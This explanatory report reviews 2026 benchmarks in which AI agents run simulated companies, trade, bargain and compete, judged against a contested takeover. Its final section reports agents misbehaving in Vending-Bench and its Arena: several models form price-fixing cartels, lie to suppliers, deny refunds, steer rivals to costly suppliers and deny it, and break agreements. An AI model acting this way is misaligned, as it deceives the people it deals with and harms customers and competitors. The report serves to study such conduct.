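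Part of the explanation may be that the larger models treated profit as the goal, though it counted for only a third of the score. The other two measures both reward growth, and were correlated at 0.76 across the models' runs. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse even with the new instructions than the lighter models had done without them.

The students are only a rough comparison. They played at home for an hour or two, and some of the later ones may have used AI despite instructions not to. They were also taking a course on this dilemma, which probably helped them. In March 2026 the project's public leaderboard, *BBB Benchmark*, still described a "recent regression by the latest state-of-the-art models". No scores are known for models released in 2026, so the decline may already have reversed.

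### CEO-Bench

Back Bay Battery has only eight rounds of decisions. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) describes a much larger simulation, released in June 2026. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription, for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the cash the company has at the end. If cash drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

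The agent has 34 tools, which it uses by writing and running Python code. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add server capacity, pay for market research, post on social media and negotiate with large customers. It can also search a database of 19 tables, including records of orders, payments and complaints. The simulation advances a week at a time, and the agent can take any number of steps within a week. At the start of each week, the harness clears the agent's history and keeps only the standing instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit, so the agent has to write its plans in that file to keep them from one week to the next.

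The market has 26 groups of customers. Every customer has a hidden budget and a hidden minimum quality, *Q*<sub>min</sub>(*C*), that depends on the price *C*. Ordinary customers accept a plan only if *C* is within their budget and the quality they perceive, *Q*, is at least *Q*<sub>min</sub>(*C*). If several plans qualify, these customers choose the one with the largest surplus, *Q* − *Q*<sub>min</sub>(*C*). If no plan qualifies when a bill is due, they cancel.

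The agent can see that a customer cancelled but not why. The price may be too high, the servers may be overloaded, or a competitor may have raised customers' expectations. The competitor follows a formula. Some of its improvements come on a preset schedule. Others depend on what the agent does, and these raise customers' expectations by a random 20% to 50% of the agent's total quality improvement so far. Customers' tastes and the economy also change during the run, so a price that worked in one month may fail a few months later.

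Chen and colleagues ran sixteen models three times each. The table gives some of the results in the revision of 22 July 2026.

| Agent | Bankruptcies | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |
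| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 |
| Fixed rules, no AI | | $15.8 million |

Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy, and only the top three models ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. Ranking models by their best run favours erratic ones. GPT-5.6 Sol came second, but its other two runs went bankrupt at around day 190. All the runs used the same seed, so the difference must come mainly from Sol's own choices, not from a harder market. An owner with only one company to entrust to a model might prefer Qwen 3.7 Max, which never went bankrupt, although it lost most of the money.

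A simple program earned more than every agent. It kept prices, usage limits and service levels fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted server capacity to recent use. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Chen and colleagues tried many combinations of settings for the program and kept the best, whereas each agent had three separate attempts. Still, the success of a nearly fixed strategy is awkward for a test of adaptation. The researchers loosely estimate that an agent could earn at most $2.2 billion, and getting much closer to that than the program did may well require real planning.

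Scoring only the final cash also lets a company score well after losing all its customers. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early but had none left by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had lost all its customers by day 420. Both companies scored well because they still had plenty of cash on day 500, but an acquirer would have gotten little besides that cash. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers to the end, but its score didn't include their future payments.

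The agents' behaviour shows some evidence of planning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three of the weaker models. Their notes also contained plans for different outcomes, and Fable 5 was still revising its strategy late in the run. Chen and colleagues counted how often the agents wrote the word "if", which is a weak measure of planning. Fable 5's development spending is more convincing evidence. It aimed 88% of that spending at particular groups of customers, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, and competitors in this market are slower to copy such targeted improvements.

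The researchers also tried a 50-day version, in which no model finished above its starting balance. A start-up usually has to spend before it earns, and 50 days may be too short to recover the money. The result could also mean that the models struggle to run a company even over a short period.

The harness made a large difference. Claude Fable 5 performed worse in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, than in the researchers' minimal harness. Both models also took far fewer steps per simulated day in those products. Chen and colleagues suspect that the products' built-in instructions suit software engineering better than management.

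*AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, put Claude Fable 5's best June run at $47.1 million, nearly four times the July figure. On the June project page, Chen and colleagues wrote that one Fable 5 run had stopped because the model refused to continue. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes took over after a refusal. GPT-5.5 also finished above $1 million in June but with only $33,000 in July. Refusals by Fable 5 can't explain that drop, so the simulator or the set of runs probably changed as well. The June and July scores are therefore not comparable.

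No CEO-Bench scores are known for models released since July. A simpler test suggests that newer models would do better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, 61% more than GPT-5.6 Sol's $9,619. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, which is about four times Astra's average.

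### EnterpriseArena

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (March 2026), Han, Qian and colleagues tested a narrower job over a longer period. In their simulation, EnterpriseArena, the agent is a company's chief financial officer for 132 months. Its main task is to keep the company from running out of cash.

Each month, the agent either closes the books to produce accurate accounts, asks investors or lenders for money, or does nothing. Before acting, it can make up to 20 enquiries, such as checking the cash balance or projecting cash flow. The accounts go out of date unless the agent closes the books, but it can't ask for money in the same month, so it has to choose between knowing how much money the company needs and trying to raise it.

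The chance that a funding request succeeds depends on the economy and the company's condition. A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, after one to six months. Loans are easier to get than investment in shares, but they add interest and repayments to the company's costs. The interest rate isn't known until the money arrives.

Suppose a company has enough cash for four months and a request for funding has a 60% chance of success. The six possible delays are equally likely, and the money would arrive in time with four of them. The chance that the request saves the company is therefore 0.6 × 4/6, or 40%. An agent that waits until cash looks dangerously low has probably waited too long. The same problem arises in a takeover, where a bidder has to secure financing before the seller demands proof of it.

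A run scores zero if the company's cash falls below zero. Otherwise the score is based on the company's final revenue and cash, with a deduction for each enquiry. Han and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and only 16% of the runs lasted all 132 months. Bigger models weren't reliably better. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) clearly beat a related one with 397 billion.

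Even a small monthly risk of failure can lead to a survival rate of 16% over eleven years. If every run had the same risk each month, that risk would be about 1.4%, since 0.986 to the power of 132 is about 0.16. Halving it would raise survival to about 40%. The real risk surely varied from month to month, because the simulated economy goes through recessions, and the models differed considerably. But the calculation shows that moderately better models could have a much higher survival rate. No results for newer models are known.

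EnterpriseArena also leaves less room for failure than a takeover contest, because the run ends at the first shortfall and the agent must never have one. Warner's board rejected Paramount's first three proposals, and Paramount still bought the company. A bidder therefore needs to know which failures it can recover from.

### Executives who disagree

The agents in these simulations deal with markets and money but have no colleagues. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to including boardroom politics. Its benchmark, from June 2026, shares the name CEO-Bench with another benchmark.

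The agent is the chief executive of a company with several divisions and decides how much money to move between them. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing advise it. Each has private information and different priorities. For instance, the head of finance might know that borrowing is about to become harder, while the head of marketing sees that an opportunity is closing. Each adviser recommends an allocation and says what would make them oppose the agent's plan. The scenarios run over several rounds, so overloading or neglecting a division can cause trouble later.

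Many of the 13 scenarios have more than one acceptable answer. A program scores each plan on four dimensions: whether the agent took all the advisers into account, whether it moved a sensible amount of money, whether it considered earlier decisions, and whether the plan stays within the company's constraints.

| Model | Advice | Boldness | History | Validity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-27B | 78 | 70 | 72 | 93 | 73.9 |
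| GPT-OSS-20B | 81 | 68 | 74 | 91 | 71.9 |
| Qwen-Plus | 74 | 61 | 67 | 86 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 63 | 65 | 82 | 65.8 |
| Nemotron-9B | 66 | 58 | 62 | 79 | 63.9 |

All five models were better at producing a plan that obeyed the rules than at deciding how much money to move. The models are all small or old, though Dai and colleagues call them frontier models. Stronger models would probably score higher, but no results for them are known.

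The ranking isn't very reliable either. Each model attempted each scenario only once. GPT-OSS-20B's plain average over the four dimensions is 78.5, slightly above Gemma's 78.25, yet Gemma has the higher overall score, so the order of the top two depends on how the program combines the marks. Nemotron-9B, the weakest model overall, scored 85.75 on the hardest group of scenarios and 58.77 on the easiest. With so few scenarios in each group, this may be due to chance.

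The bigger problem is the lack of separate advisers. In the version Dai and colleagues tested, one model simulates all four executives and makes the chief executive's decision in a single pass. The model has every executive's private information from the start. No executive can hide a fact, exaggerate a risk or refuse to carry out the plan. Real executives can also have personal reasons for their advice, such as the pay package the Ellisons mentioned to David Zaslav. A better test would use separate agents that see different documents and have different goals.

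*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) includes clients who mislead the agent. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year, managing employees and choosing contracts. About 35% of clients secretly increase the amount of work after the agent has accepted a job, according to an AI-Radar article also called *YC-Bench*, so the agent has to learn which clients to trust. He and colleagues ran twelve models with three seeds each, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of $1.27 million. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, but none has a known score on this test.

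### Compared with a takeover

Judging by their published designs, none of these five simulations lets the agent buy a rival or includes a board of directors, voting shareholders or a regulator. The other parties that do appear are mostly represented by formulas.

| Simulation | The agent's decisions | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Back Bay Battery | sales forecasts, prices and research | a programmed market and a rule for dismissal |
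| CEO-Bench (Chen and colleagues) | almost all the company's operations | customers and competitors that follow formulas |
| EnterpriseArena | accounts and funding | investors and lenders, represented by probabilities |
| CEO-Bench (Dai and colleagues) | money for each division | four executives simulated by the agent's own model |
| YC-Bench | employees and contracts | clients, some of them dishonest |

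The dismissal rule in Back Bay Battery is the nearest thing to a board, but a player about to lose the job can't ask for another year or explain why sales were poor. Chen and colleagues left compliance and fundraising out of their simulation to keep each run affordable. EnterpriseArena has fundraising, but the agent can only choose between debt and shares, name an amount and wait for the result. It can't offer a personal guarantee, as Larry Ellison did, or put together a group of investors.

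CEO-Bench's negotiations with large customers come closer to a takeover. They involve several rounds of offers, and customers may reply late or walk away. Chen and colleagues had these customers decide by explicit rules, based on price and quality, so that the agent couldn't talk them into a bad deal. In Vending-Bench, they note, a language model plays the suppliers, and an agent can profit from unrealistic promises. But persuasion is a large part of a takeover, and one of the main questions for Warner's board was whether to believe Paramount's promises about its money. Simulated directors who follow a formula would ignore even a good argument, but having a language model play them risks letting the agent win with a bad one.

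The simulations also proceed at a regular pace, and time stops while the agent thinks. In CEO-Bench, an agent can spend a hundred steps on a single week without missing anything. Paramount, by contrast, had only hours on 4 December to improve its takeover offer. A takeover simulation would have to keep the clock running while the agent worked.

CEO-Bench uses separate random-number generators for its different parts, so a change in one area doesn't alter the chance events in another. With the same seed, for example, market research always uncovers new groups of customers in the same order, whatever the agent spends on advertising. A takeover simulation built this way would let an evaluator replay a contest with one offer changed and be fairly sure that any difference in the result came from the offer.

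That replay would be a poor guide to a real contest if its rival were as simple as the one in CEO-Bench, which the agent can't bluff, outbid or persuade to settle. The CEO-Bench rival also has no budget that could run out, whereas much of Paramount's task was to work out how much Netflix would bid.

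## Competing and bargaining with other agents

A programmed market has a best strategy, even if nobody has found it. When other agents are also trying to win, the best strategy depends on what they do. An agent's score then depends on which other agents are playing, so two agents can swap places in a ranking when the other agents change, even if the two themselves stay the same.

Suppose a target is worth $120 a share to the agent under test, which submits one sealed bid against one rival. A frugal agent bids $100 and an eager one bids $112. Some rivals are cautious and bid $95, and others are determined and bid $108. The agent's profit per share is then:

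| | Cautious rival | Determined rival |
|---|---|---|
| Frugal agent | $20 | $0 |
| Eager agent | $8 | $8 |

The frugal agent earns more on average if over 40% of its rivals are cautious, and the eager agent earns more otherwise. An evaluator could therefore reverse the ranking by choosing different rivals. An agent that worked out which kind of rival it faced and bid $100 or $112 accordingly would average $14 against an even mix of rivals, compared with $10 for the frugal agent and $8 for the eager one. A bidder in a takeover needs this ability, but a test with only one kind of rival can't measure it.

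### CEO Arena

In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents run eight companies in the same market for 500 simulated days. The companies start with identical assets, including $500,000 in cash, and sell three grades of product to three groups of customers. Each week the agents set prices, stock levels and budgets for marketing, product development and service. They can also build capacity, buy market research and submit sealed bids for large orders. Customers choose among all the companies' offers or buy nothing, so when one company gains sales, another often loses them. The agents can see their rivals' prices but not their accounts, and they can't message each other.

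A company's score is its final cash plus the liquidation value of its stock, minus what the company was worth at the start. It depends on the strength of the rivals and the luck of the market as well as the agent's skill. To separate these, Yan and colleagues use a method called matched replacement. They run the market with the agent, then run it again with a fixed set of rules, called Rule, in charge of the same company. Both runs use the same seed and the same seven rival models, but the rivals can react differently. The comparison shows how much the agent gained for its own company and how much its presence helped or hurt each rival. The sum of these changes is the agent's effect on the whole market.

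Eight models and Rule can form nine groups of eight. Yan and colleagues ran each group with three seeds, for a total of 27 main runs and 24 results per agent. They also did 26 robustness runs. Eighteen repeated all nine groups twice more with one of the seeds, and the other eight replaced each model in turn with a company that never changed its initial settings. The table gives the main results in thousands of dollars. The last three columns compare each model with Rule.

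| Agent | Average score | Bankruptcies (of 24) | Own company | Seven rivals | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | 0 | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 0 | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | 0 | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| Rule | −47 | 0 | | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 1 | +14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | 0 | −53 | +109 | +56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | 3 | −55 | −518 | −573 |
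| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | 3 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | 9 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

Only three of the eight models made money on average, and Rule beat the other five. But the researchers had tuned its rules beforehand, as with the fixed program in CEO-Bench.

GPT-5.6 Sol's rivals lost more than it gained, so the market as a whole was worse off. GPT-6 Astra reduced the total loss in the markets containing all eight models, but those markets still lost money. Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity and took more sales than Astra did, while Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue. Yan and colleagues offer these differences only as a possible explanation.

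Whether an agent helps or harms its rivals also depends on what it replaces. In the one seed for which Yan and colleagues ran both comparisons, Astra's rivals did $170,000 better than Rule's rivals, but $152,000 worse than the rivals of the company that never changed its settings.

The repeated runs also show that a contest is hard to replay against live opponents, which, unlike the competitor in CEO-Bench, don't follow a formula. The seed fixes the economy's random events but not the models' choices. With the same seed, replacing Rule with Gemini 3.8 Flash was worth $452,000 to GPT-5.6 Sol in one repetition and $40,000 in another, but cost Sol $5,000 in a third.

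Only four of the 56 effects of one model on another were larger on average than their standard deviation. The median standard deviation was about $114,000, so an evaluator would need about 21 repetitions to get the standard error of a typical effect down to $25,000. A takeover test in which models play the rivals would have the same problem. The overall ranking was much steadier, and when averaged over the three runs with that seed, it matched the main ranking exactly.

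### CoffeeBench

Evaluators can avoid some of this difficulty by testing one model at a time against the same opponents. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) simulates a coffee supply chain of two farmers, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. The model under test runs Roaster A. Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 run the other five firms in every test, but they react to what Roaster A does, so their behavior isn't fixed. Firms list goods for sale, make offers, send each other messages and buy on credit, and each tries to maximize its own net income.

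The table gives average net income over three runs, in thousands of dollars.

| Who runs Roaster A | Roaster A | Roaster B (always Sonnet 5.5) | All six firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.9 | 2.2 | 44.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.4 | 3.5 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6 | −0.4 | 51.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 38.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.6 | 3.5 | 35.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 33.4 |
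| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.5 | 0.2 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.2 | −1.0 | 29.5 |
| Fixed rules | 3.2 | 10.3 | 34.8 |
| A firm that does nothing | −2.8 | 15.7 | 14.6 |

The middle column shows how much a score depends on the opponent. The same model, with the same settings, earned between −$1,000 and $15,700 as Roaster B, depending on which model ran Roaster A. It did worst against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the weakest of the eight models, and better against the much stronger GPT-6 Astra. Gemini traded at a gross margin of only 8%, and a competitor that sells too cheaply can make the market unprofitable for everyone. Similarly, in CEO Arena, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost its rivals the most money and lost money itself. Takeovers have a similar problem when a rival falls for the winner's curse and overbids.

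Sonnet 5.5 earned the most as Roaster A, mainly by bargaining hard with the farmers. Its offers averaged 15% below their asking prices, and it paid about $4 a kilogram for unroasted beans, while other models paid $5 to $7. The two farmers together earned $3,100 in its runs and $5,000 to $13,000 in other models' runs. Hard bargaining worked partly because the farmers had only two roasters to sell to. Sonnet 5.5's lead in earnings over Astra is within the variation between runs.

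Because CoffeeBench's opponents are fixed, new models are easy to add and compare with earlier ones, whereas adding a ninth model to CEO Arena would mean running new groups. But CoffeeBench might partly measure how well a model deals with Sonnet 5.5, which runs the other firms. Sugiura and colleagues checked this by retesting five of the models for 30 days with a weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash, in charge of those firms. The order of the five didn't change, although Astra's income more than doubled. The models' job mattered more, with Claude Opus 5.5 doing best as a farmer and Astra as a retailer, though the differences between the leading farmers were small.

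### From scripted rivals to live ones

Rankings changed much more in *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), where each agent manages a football club for 20 simulated years, trading players, negotiating contracts and answering to a board that can fire it. *FM-Bench* first tested 15 models one at a time against 15 scripted clubs, then put all 15 in one league with one scripted club.

Claude Fable 5 came first both against the scripted clubs and in the shared league. But Kimi K2.6 fell from second against the scripted clubs to ninth in the shared league, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from ninth to third and MiniMax M3 from 14th to seventh. The rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.58, where 1 would mean they were identical. Some of the difference is probably chance, because Wang and colleagues ran the shared league only once, with a different seed from the three they used for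 the scripted clubs.

Titles were also harder to keep in the shared league. In each of the four best runs against the scripts, the model's club reached a point after which it won the title every year. In the shared league, ten different models won the title, and the champion kept it only twice in 19 attempts. Claude Fable 5 went from one transfer offer every two seasons to 4.6 a season. An agent that can dominate a weak field may never have had to defend a lead, and a takeover bidder has to expect rivals to respond to every successful move.

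The transfer market also resembles a takeover negotiation in that a seller has a hidden minimum price, which rises each time the seller rejects a bid. Against the scripts, the typical model needed 30 offers for each purchase and Fable 5 needed nine. A program that could see the hidden prices needed one. Starting with a low bid and raising it gradually, as Paramount may have done with Warner, costs more in a market where each rejection raises the minimum price.

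The twenty competing retailers in *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) were mostly older models, and one never managed to submit a valid bid for stock. The other nineteen therefore had one fewer bidder to beat, and their scores would probably have been different if that model had formatted its bids better.

### TradeWar

Agents in these markets mostly compete through prices. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), six simulated countries negotiate in ordinary language over tariffs and shares of each other's markets. They hold one round of negotiations a year for five years. A program then carries out the deals they sign, except for any terms that break its rules. Each quarter, exporters deliver what they can, and the countries learn only afterwards how the deals affected their economies.

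A deal can also hurt countries that had no part in it. Suppose a country gets 50% of its machinery from B, 30% from C and 20% from D, and then signs an agreement that raises D's share to 40%. The program cuts B to 37.5% and C to 22.5%. If D's factories can't meet the extra demand, the importing country also runs short of machinery. Similarly, a merger that both sides wanted can still fail between signing and closing.

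Kong and colleagues ran 100 games between five types of agent. In each game, one type controlled three countries and another controlled the other three. The score combined growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and whether a country met its trade targets.

| Agent | Proposals accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model | 75% | 57.1 |
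| Language model with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

TACTIC, Kong and colleagues' own design, also keeps a profile of each opponent, plans its offers and reviews the results of earlier deals. All three language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results are useful for comparing designs but provide little evidence about current models.

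Kong and colleagues conclude that the rate of agreement is a poor guide to the value of the agreements. Their table only partly supports this, since the five agents rank in the same order by both measures. The individual negotiations are better evidence. In some, the two sides reached an agreement too vague for the program to carry out. In others, they signed valid terms that achieved little because the exporter had no spare capacity. Someone grading only the conversations would have counted both kinds as successes.

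TACTIC improved with practice. Over 20 successive games against the basic language model, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that kept no memory between games reached only 65.2. A company that makes many acquisitions might benefit from such learning, but most targets are sold only once. The opponent also mattered. Against the fixed rules, the agent with memory outscored TACTIC by 65.4 to 63.1, although each figure comes from only five games.

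### Cattle Trade

Hidden offers and bluffing play a larger part in *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026), a version of a German card game. Four players try to collect complete sets of four animal cards. A player's score is the total value of its complete sets multiplied by the number of sets. The same card can therefore be worth far more to one player than to another, as a target company can be worth more to one bidder than to another.

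Players auction animal cards to each other. The player selling a card can keep it by paying the highest bidder the amount of the bid, a little like Netflix's right to match Paramount's offer. A player can also challenge an opponent who holds the same animal, offering money cards face down. Some money cards are worth zero, so the offer may be a bluff. The opponent can take the money unseen and give up its cards, or make a hidden counteroffer. If it makes a counteroffer, the players swap the money, and whoever offered more wins the cards.

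Müller and Müller tested seven low-cost models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, and three simple programs in 242 games. Gemini 3 Flash won 73% of its games in the main comparison. A program that kept track of everyone's cards and money came second, ahead of the other six models.

Results varied with the mix of opponents. When the opponents included two copies of the card-tracking program, only Gemini 3 Flash still won most of its games. Most models did better against two copies of a program that spent cautiously. Each model played each mix only four times, so the size of these differences is very uncertain.

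Several models made mistakes that the programs never made, such as bidding more money than they had. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite once challenged an opponent when it had no money, so the opponent could beat its empty offer for almost nothing. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, bluffed opponents who had no money and made large offers to rich ones. DeepSeek V3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds, though nobody was bidding against it. The rules help explain this, because an auction ends only when every player passes in the same round. The programs often raised their own bids too.

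All seven models ran at a low reasoning setting. Much stronger models have appeared since, but we know of no results for them. The game is therefore more useful for learning what to look for in a bidder than for judging how well current agents bid.

### Deals that need several parties

A takeover usually needs the consent of several groups that want different things. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) tests language models in this kind of negotiation, with six parties bargaining over a development project. Each party has secret scores for the possible terms and a minimum total it will accept. Five of the six must agree, including two that have a veto. In some versions, one party is greedy or tries to wreck the deal.

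The voting rule can affect the outcome as much as the negotiators' skill does. Suppose each of six parties has an independent 80% chance of accepting a proposal. The proposal passes 90% of the time if it needs four votes, 66% if it needs five, and 26% if it needs all six. If it needs five votes and two parties have a veto, it passes 52% of the time. Agreement rates from tests with different rules are therefore not comparable. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) compares voting rules directly, but in only 18 games.

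An agent's willingness to agree also depends on its instructions. The cooperative prompt in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) tells agents to empathize with the other parties and says that reaching an agreement is very important as long as they get their minimum score. An agent that agrees readily under this prompt may just be following instructions, so its success rate wouldn't show how it would behave if a client had told it to get the best price.

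More recently, researchers have tried to make the negotiations more realistic. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) derives its games from real negotiations, so not all of the parties' interests are invented by a designer. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiate repeatedly and receive information about how far to trust the others, but, as the title suggests, this information doesn't guarantee an agreement.

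Coalitions of shareholders work differently from these six-party deals because votes depend on the number of shares. If three funds own 40%, 35% and 25% of a company, any two can approve a merger, so the smallest fund has as much voting power as the largest. The bidder also has less freedom to bargain with shareholders separately. In the United States, for example, a tender offer must pay every shareholder the same price, so the bidder can't win the last few votes with a special concession, as a party in the development game can. It has to find one offer that suits enough holders, some of whom want a quick sale while others would wait for a higher price.

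### What none of the tests includes

Each of these tests covers something a takeover requires. CEO Arena and FM-Bench have rivals that react over a long period, and Cattle Trade has hidden offers. TradeWar has signed terms with delayed consequences, and the six-party negotiations have votes and vetoes. CoffeeBench comes closest to combining long competition with open-ended bargaining, but no tested model sent the rival roaster a message in its main runs. Almost all the talking was between buyers and sellers.

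Judging by their published rules, none of the tests lets one participant buy another. None has a court or a competition regulator that can block a deal, and no agent has to assemble outside investors whose commitments depend on one another. The participants also negotiate mostly for themselves, whereas a target's directors act for shareholders and may have interests of their own. FM-Bench has a board, but it is part of the program, and no rival can bypass it and appeal directly to the owners, as Paramount did.

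Agreements in these studies are also harder to get out of than those in a takeover. Kong and colleagues leave renegotiable commitments to future work, and in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* the first deal to pass is final. Under that rule, Paramount would have lost on 4 December, when Warner signed with Netflix.

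## Misconduct and misuse when agents are rewarded for winning

A bidder in a contested takeover, whether a person or an AI agent, can often gain by misleading someone or breaking a promise. Most of the simulations described so far give agents little opportunity to do this. In TradeWar, for instance, Kong and colleagues' program carries out any valid deal the countries sign. By contrast, agents in Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Andon Labs' vending-machine test, make promises by email, and nothing enforces them.

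### Vending-Bench Arena

In a simulation by Andon Labs, each agent starts with $500 and has one year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent looks for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers refund requests. It pays $2 a day for the location, and its run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to change the terms of a deal, so the agent also has to deal with other parties' dishonesty. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

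In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each one only on its own bank balance. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so the agents are under constant pressure to cut prices, though they would all earn more if they agreed not to.

Andon Labs also searches the agents' emails, notes and reasoning for misconduct. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

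The table summarizes the conduct reported during 2026, in solo runs as well as in the Arena.

| Model | Month | Price-fixing | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | yes | yes |
| GPT-5.5 | April | none found | none found |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | yes, but less often | none found |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | in all six Arena games | yes |
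| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | yes | none found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | considered and refused | yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | none found | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | September | none found | yes |

### From cartels to invented quotes

Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel, according to Claude World. The price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reported that the model also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and later denied it. It told one supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had been ordering from that supplier's competitors, and got 40% off. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes.

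In April, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) called GPT-5.5's tactics clean, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The article relied on a post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, but later posts by Andon Labs support his account. The prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real, and in June it never accepted an invitation to collude.

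*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but found no sign of the earlier models' deception. After one agreement, the model raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and it threatened a price war against a rival that undercut the agreed level. It also managed its business worse than Opus 4.7 did, and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. Andon Labs suspects that the model's very long reasoning filled its working memory too often and made it forget things, so its better conduct may not explain the worse management.

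Claude Fable 5 returned to the earlier pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Fable 5 started every cartel and Opus 4.8 joined when invited. Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but that explains only part of the difference.

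In the July game, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a busy tourist street. They wrote to one another under human names, and knew that their rivals were models but not which ones. Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

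Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. At $2.15, each agent sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60. Once the others match its price, each makes $19.20, so Sol's betrayal costs it 30 cents a day from then on, provided the price stops falling.

Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, arguing that undercutting was competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulation's "management" and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

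TechFeed reported that Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported the highest balance, $11,182, for Opus 5, but that was its average when it ran a machine with no rivals. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts are hard to interpret, because an agent that secretly undercuts a cartel deceives its partners but gives customers a lower price.

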